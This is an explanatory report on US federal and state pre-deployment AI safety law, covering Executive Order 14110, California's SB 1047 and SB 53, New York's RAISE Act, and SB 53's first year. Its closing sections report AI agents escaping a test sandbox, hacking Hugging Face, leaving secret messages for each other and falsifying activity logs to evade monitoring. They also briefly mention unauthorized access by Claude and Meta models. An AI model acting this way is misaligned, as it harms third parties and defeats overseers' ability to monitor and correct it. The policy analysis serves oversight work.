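# US federal and state law on pre-deployment AI safety: Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

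## What a law can require before release, and Executive Order 14110

Pre-deployment AI safety law governs what developers of powerful AI models must do before they release a model to customers or the public. The US Congress has passed no general statute on the subject. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state.

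### Five kinds of requirement

Lawmakers who want a developer to account for safety before release have about five tools. The mildest is a reporting requirement, under which the company gives information to a government that need not publish it. A transparency mandate requires the company to publish the information itself, but no official decides whether the model is safe. Under an audit requirement, an outside examiner checks whether the company's safety measures exist and work.

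A release standard regulates the model itself by forbidding its release if the risk is too high. The developer first judges whether the model meets the standard, and a regulator or court may later disagree. American carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and are held responsible if they get it wrong. Pre-approval is stricter because nobody may train or release the model until a public authority permits it, which is how new drugs reach the American market. A single law can combine several of these tools, but only a release standard or pre-approval can make it illegal to release a dangerous model, since the other three leave that decision to the company.

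Pre-approval drew prominent support in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar, short legislative framework. It called for an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To qualify, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Opponents replied that licensing favors companies already big enough to afford it, including OpenAI. Congress enacted neither proposal.

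### Training compute as a threshold

Any AI safety law has to define which models it covers. American lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and SB 53 uses the same number.

A developer can work out the figure on paper. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how each parameter should change to improve it. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion tokens of text (2 × 10^13):

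6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is just above the threshold. Training the same model on half the text would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, at around 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was probably above every model then on sale.

Training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms and cleaner data let a later model match an earlier one with far fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which makes it more capable without adding to its training compute. So over time, more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. When the Commerce Department proposed writing the threshold into a regulation, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to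 it in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024).

Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. A company knows its compute before training starts, an outsider can check the figure against records of chips and electricity, and the threshold spares universities and small firms the paperwork. Tests of what a model can do come later, cost more, and give results that vary with the tester's skill. This seems right for a reporting requirement, where the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to file some forms. The argument is weaker for a release standard, because a dangerous model below the threshold would escape the one rule able to stop it.

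### Section 4.2 of the order

Biden's order used compute as a temporary criterion. Its official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied the reporting duties to any "dual-use foundation model", and the definition of that term depended on danger. Such a model was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many targets; and evading human control through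 deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards for users.

Nobody can tell whether a model fits that description until it has been built and tested. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and update them regularly, and it set interim thresholds of 10^26 training operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The second threshold is a thousand times lower, which suggests the drafters knew that models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in how dangerous they are.

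Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything. The order covered machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, so it would take about a month in practice.

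Section 4.2 gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. A company had to describe its current and planned training, including its defenses against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how it protected them. It also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.

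The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, a company had to give the government test results only if it had already tested for any of four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The section gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. If a company's tests showed that its model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company had to report the result, but it could release the model immediately afterward without violating the order.

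Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden based this directive on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions.

### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

A president needs legal authority to impose duties on private companies. To require the reports from American developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information and require reports, including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, had long used this power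 to survey particular industries.

Critics argued that the order went well beyond a survey, in which the government asks an industry what it can produce and writes a study. They saw a continuing duty to report on private research, with no end date and no defense contract involved, as regulation that Congress had never passed. Supporters replied that section 705 covers reports and record-keeping and doesn't limit how often the government may ask for them. They also argued that a government that may want to buy these models, or defend against them, needs to know who is building them and whether a thief could take the weights. This second argument supports requiring reports on training plans and security better than it supports requiring reports on tests of a model's power to influence events. No court ruled on the dispute while the order was in force.

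The choice of statute also explains why the order was so mild. A power to collect information can support a reporting requirement, but it does not allow anyone to block a product.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed to make the duty permanent by adding it to the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys, a category that critics thought too narrow to cover it. Mayer Brown's law firm briefing *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) traces the proposal to Executive Order 14110's instruction to use the act.

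The proposed rule would have required "covered U.S. persons" to report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months involving any model above 10^26 operations or any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau raised the networking speed that brings a cluster under the rule from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. After receiving a notice, it would have sent the company follow-up questions. Covered persons with nothing to report would have had to affirm that each quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of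 AI policy documents. The entry, from a copy collected in mid-November 2024, lists the rule as not yet final, and Commerce never finalized it.

### The revocation

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148. That order revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once, citing "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical" practices across the government, but gave no reason specific to AI. Executive Order 14179 followed three days later, with the stated aims of removing barriers to American AI innovation, securing the country's dominance in the field, and keeping AI systems free of ideological bias. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with those aims. The administration has kept to this rationale. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a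 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later Trump order aimed mainly at state AI laws, opens by citing Executive Order 14179.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the instruction to collect reports and removed the basis for the proposed rule. Developers no longer had to tell the federal government about planned training runs or hand over their test results. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to use it to require such reports again.

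The government's own AI testing continued under the Trump administration because it had never depended on legal compulsion. After Biden's order, NIST had set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Under these agreements, NIST would "receive access to major new models" from both companies before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover the other leading developers or require anyone to publish results. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

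### Federal testing since 2025

As of December 2026, federal testing of models before release is still voluntary, though more of it is now set out in writing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Government access can therefore come well before any public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

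*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a notable departure for an administration that had favored deregulation.

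Under Trump's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not a compute threshold. This addresses the main complaint against compute thresholds, since the tests measure a dangerous capability directly. However, outsiders cannot see what result makes a model "covered", and the tests look only at cyber capability, while Biden's definition also included biological weapons and loss of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE, assess the tests while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

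The framework itself is also not public. Officials finished it in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary. In June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review while the White House pressed Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines.

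On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his government issued an export-control directive telling Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company complied while calling the rationale wrong. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers. Biden's order never gave officials that kind of power. The government can evidently halt a model when it wants to, but it has no published standard that would let a developer know in advance when that will happen.

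After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, the administration turned to the companies again, and on September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing part of this. The accord leaves open that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The accord does not make the audit a legal requirement,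 and the audit covers only a company's controls, so the company still decides whether to release a given model.

The federal office that tests AI systems, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly equipped to check any of this. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

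Congress has not passed a binding rule, though it has come closer than at any time since 2023. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that same week (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to move a separate AI safety bill at about the same time, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican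 objection*).

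## California's SB 53: what the law requires

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, that would have set a standard for releasing AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. On September 29, 2025, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which requires disclosure instead.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Its central clause barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks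 on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

If the state's Attorney General disagreed with a developer's judgment of the risk, he could have sued and asked a court for an injunction. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. American courts routinely judge unreasonable risk in negligence cases, but they had never done so for a frontier AI model, so companies could not be sure which risks a court would find unreasonable.

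Before training a model, a developer also had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its control. Before release, it had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A violation that killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

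Wiener argued for SB 1047 on the grounds that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act. "Let's just get out ahead of it," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported him. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, argued that it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub.

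Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but had two main objections to the bill. He argued that its threshold, based on compute and cost, would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict rules to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

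The gap raised in the first objection is real, but it is a reason to cover more models, not to drop the standard. The second objection is weaker because a general-purpose model is used in many settings. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

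### The working group and the late cuts

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that work, took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

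Bommasani and colleagues argued that the state should require AI developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and publish too little of it. To help outsiders check this information, they recommended legal protection for independent evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

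Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened it further in July 2025. The committee's analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes amendments that added yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The amendments also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups.

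The audit requirement lasted less than two months. A second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". These are the main ones:

| | Earlier 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
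| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of in-house use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

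A few late changes made the bill stricter. For example, the July draft defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that threshold to 50.

Nobody has established who asked for each cut. The legislature does not publish that information. When the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, but his office confirmed talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic.

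The loss of the audits mattered most, because they were the main way for an outsider to verify what a company published. Without them, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The higher revenue threshold also conflicts with the advice of the working group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Three trade associations, including CalChamber, quoted that warning to the legislature. Lawmakers conceded in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left that problem for later legislation. The law Newsom signed also uses the same compute threshold he had criticized a year earlier.

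Anthropic supported the final bill. It preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on the safety information they published voluntarily.

### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

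The public cannot easily tell which companies these are, because the act does not require anyone to publish a model's training compute. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, could name only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large one.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a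 person did it. LawAI points out that this excludes a cyberattack directed by a human, however large. The July draft had included models that "assist in" a cyberattack.

### The framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework, its written procedures for dealing with catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

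- **Measuring risk:** the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside assessors, and the use of recognized standards and best practices.
- **Acting on the results:** the safeguards the company applies, how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
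- **Security and emergencies:** how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
- **Governance:** when it updates the framework, and how it makes sure that its staff follow it.

The company decides what to write under each topic, and the law does not set a threshold or name a safeguard that every company must use. However, the law requires the company to "comply with" its framework, so whatever it writes becomes a legal obligation. For example, a company might promise not to release a model capable of helping novices make a biological weapon until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. If the company released such a model without that test, the Attorney General could sue. Before SB 53, the company would only have broken a voluntary promise.

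The weakness of this design is that a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. Committing to "appropriate" testing is legally safer than committing to a specific test, because the vaguer promise is much harder to violate. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring safety plans to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule, so it depends on public pressure to keep the promises specific.

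Companies can also change the commitments in their frameworks. They must review the framework at least once a year, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to accept the justification. A company about to break one of its own rules can therefore rewrite the rule, release the model, and publish the new version and justification up to 30 days later. Anyone can still compare the two versions once the new one is public.

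### Release, in-house use and incidents

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with new models.

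The company may publish the report on release day, which gives outsiders no time to study it before the model reaches customers. The July draft would also have required a company to explain why it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the final law dropped that requirement.

Some risks arise before release, when a company uses a powerful model internally to write code or do research. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The trade associations still objected, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that hackers or foreign governments might steal the documents.

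All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
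4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind of incident can become reportable before anyone is harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Industry groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets it file an amended report later. Members of the public can also report incidents.

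The public will learn little directly from these reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and the office must anonymize and aggregate the information in its annual summaries, which begin in January 2027.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban covers reasonable statements made in good faith.

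Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to see the unredacted safety plan and audit report on request, but SB 53 contains no such right.

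A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Trade groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and unsuccessfully asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is a small penalty for a deliberate violation. It is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a large frontier developer, and a company could easily earn more by releasing a model a week early.

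The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Whistleblowers

Without audits, a company's own employees are best placed to notice that it is breaking its framework. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

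Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, a court could read that phrase to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities.

The narrower protection for employees disappointed several early supporters. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was big enough to qualify. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that wider protection would have exposed companies to unfair disclosures and put trade secrets at risk.

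SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, and they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. The newspaper was therefore wrong to report that the law does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs. Other employees have some protection under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, including violations of SB 53. For example, an engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company skipped a test its framework requires is protected if they tell the Attorney General.

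The main gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections concerns dangers that break no law. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, even though the company has followed its framework, is protected only if they count as a covered employee. The act doesn't protect contractors whether or not the company has followed its framework. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested covering a broader range of risks than violations of law, because a company can do something dangerous without doing anything illegal.

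The remedies are also uneven. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard favors the employee. But the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, which sees a private lawsuit as the stronger deterrent. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the act is ambiguous about what an employee could win in such a lawsuit.

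### One model at two companies

Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in the initial run and 0.5 × 10^26 in later reinforcement learning. The law adds the two stages together, for a total of 2 × 10^26, so both models are frontier models. One company had $2 billion in revenue last year, while the other had $100 million and paid for the training with investors' money.

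The $2 billion company and the $100 million company both become frontier developers when training begins, and both must tell covered employees about their whistleblower rights. Only the $2 billion company must also publish a framework and provide an anonymous reporting channel.

Each company then uses its model in-house for six months. On the default schedule, the larger company sends the state two confidential summaries of its risk assessments for that period. It must also keep any commitments in its framework about in-house use. The smaller company sends nothing unless a critical safety incident occurs, which both companies must report by the same deadlines.

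If tests at both companies show that the model could give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, the larger company must summarize that finding in its transparency report. It may still release the model unless its own framework forbids this. If it breaks the framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The smaller company can publish a report that lists the model's languages and intended uses and leaves out the test result, as long as it doesn't claim that the model is safe.

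SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so if each training run had cost more than $100 million, the bill would have barred both companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, each can publish its report and release the model on the same day, without anyone's permission.

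## SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That July, OpenAI models being tested broke into another company's computer systems, and the state office that receives incident reports concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. By December, California's Attorney General had sued OpenAI under two older laws. Legislators, who had cut audits from SB 53 a year earlier, had also proposed placing outside auditors inside AI companies.

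### What developers published

Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI assigns the model to one of three tiers, each with different safeguards. It publishes test results for individual models in system cards.

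SB 53 does not require any official to review these documents. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades the general safety practices of nine leading developers twice a year in its AI Safety Index, which does not measure compliance with SB 53. The mid-2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 does little to stop this because companies can rewrite their frameworks.

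### The Midas Project's complaints

In February, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks under its older Preparedness Framework, and The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards in case the model deceived or sabotaged its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. If a court accepted this reply, OpenAI would benefit from its own unclear drafting.

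The September complaint is easier to check. The Frontier Governance Framework promises a tier for each of the four risks, but Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did test the models under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

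OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. That could be reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover, but it doesn't explain the missing assessment of loss of control. If OpenAI never made that assessment, it appears to have broken its framework. If it made one and left it out of the system cards, it may have broken SB 53's separate requirement that large developers summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model.

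California has not announced a finding on either complaint.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off the safety filters used in its public products and placed the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

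The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. About 700 AI agents took part and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The company maintains that it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

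After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found similar incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations without authorization. Meta has also disclosed unauthorized access by its models.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, three require actual harm:

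| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, causing death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights, and no injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No deaths or injuries, and limited financial damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
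| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Agents falsified some of their activity logs | Arguable |

OpenAI lost control of its models, but SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or physically injures someone. Models could attack other companies for weeks without meeting that condition.

The fourth kind requires no harm. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

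It was unclear at first whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In late August, the AI research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Developers monitor their agents partly by reading those logs, so falsifying them seems a clear case of deception to subvert monitoring.

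The condition about testing also looks satisfied. SB 53's testing exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not considered an attack on a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that description is too broad.

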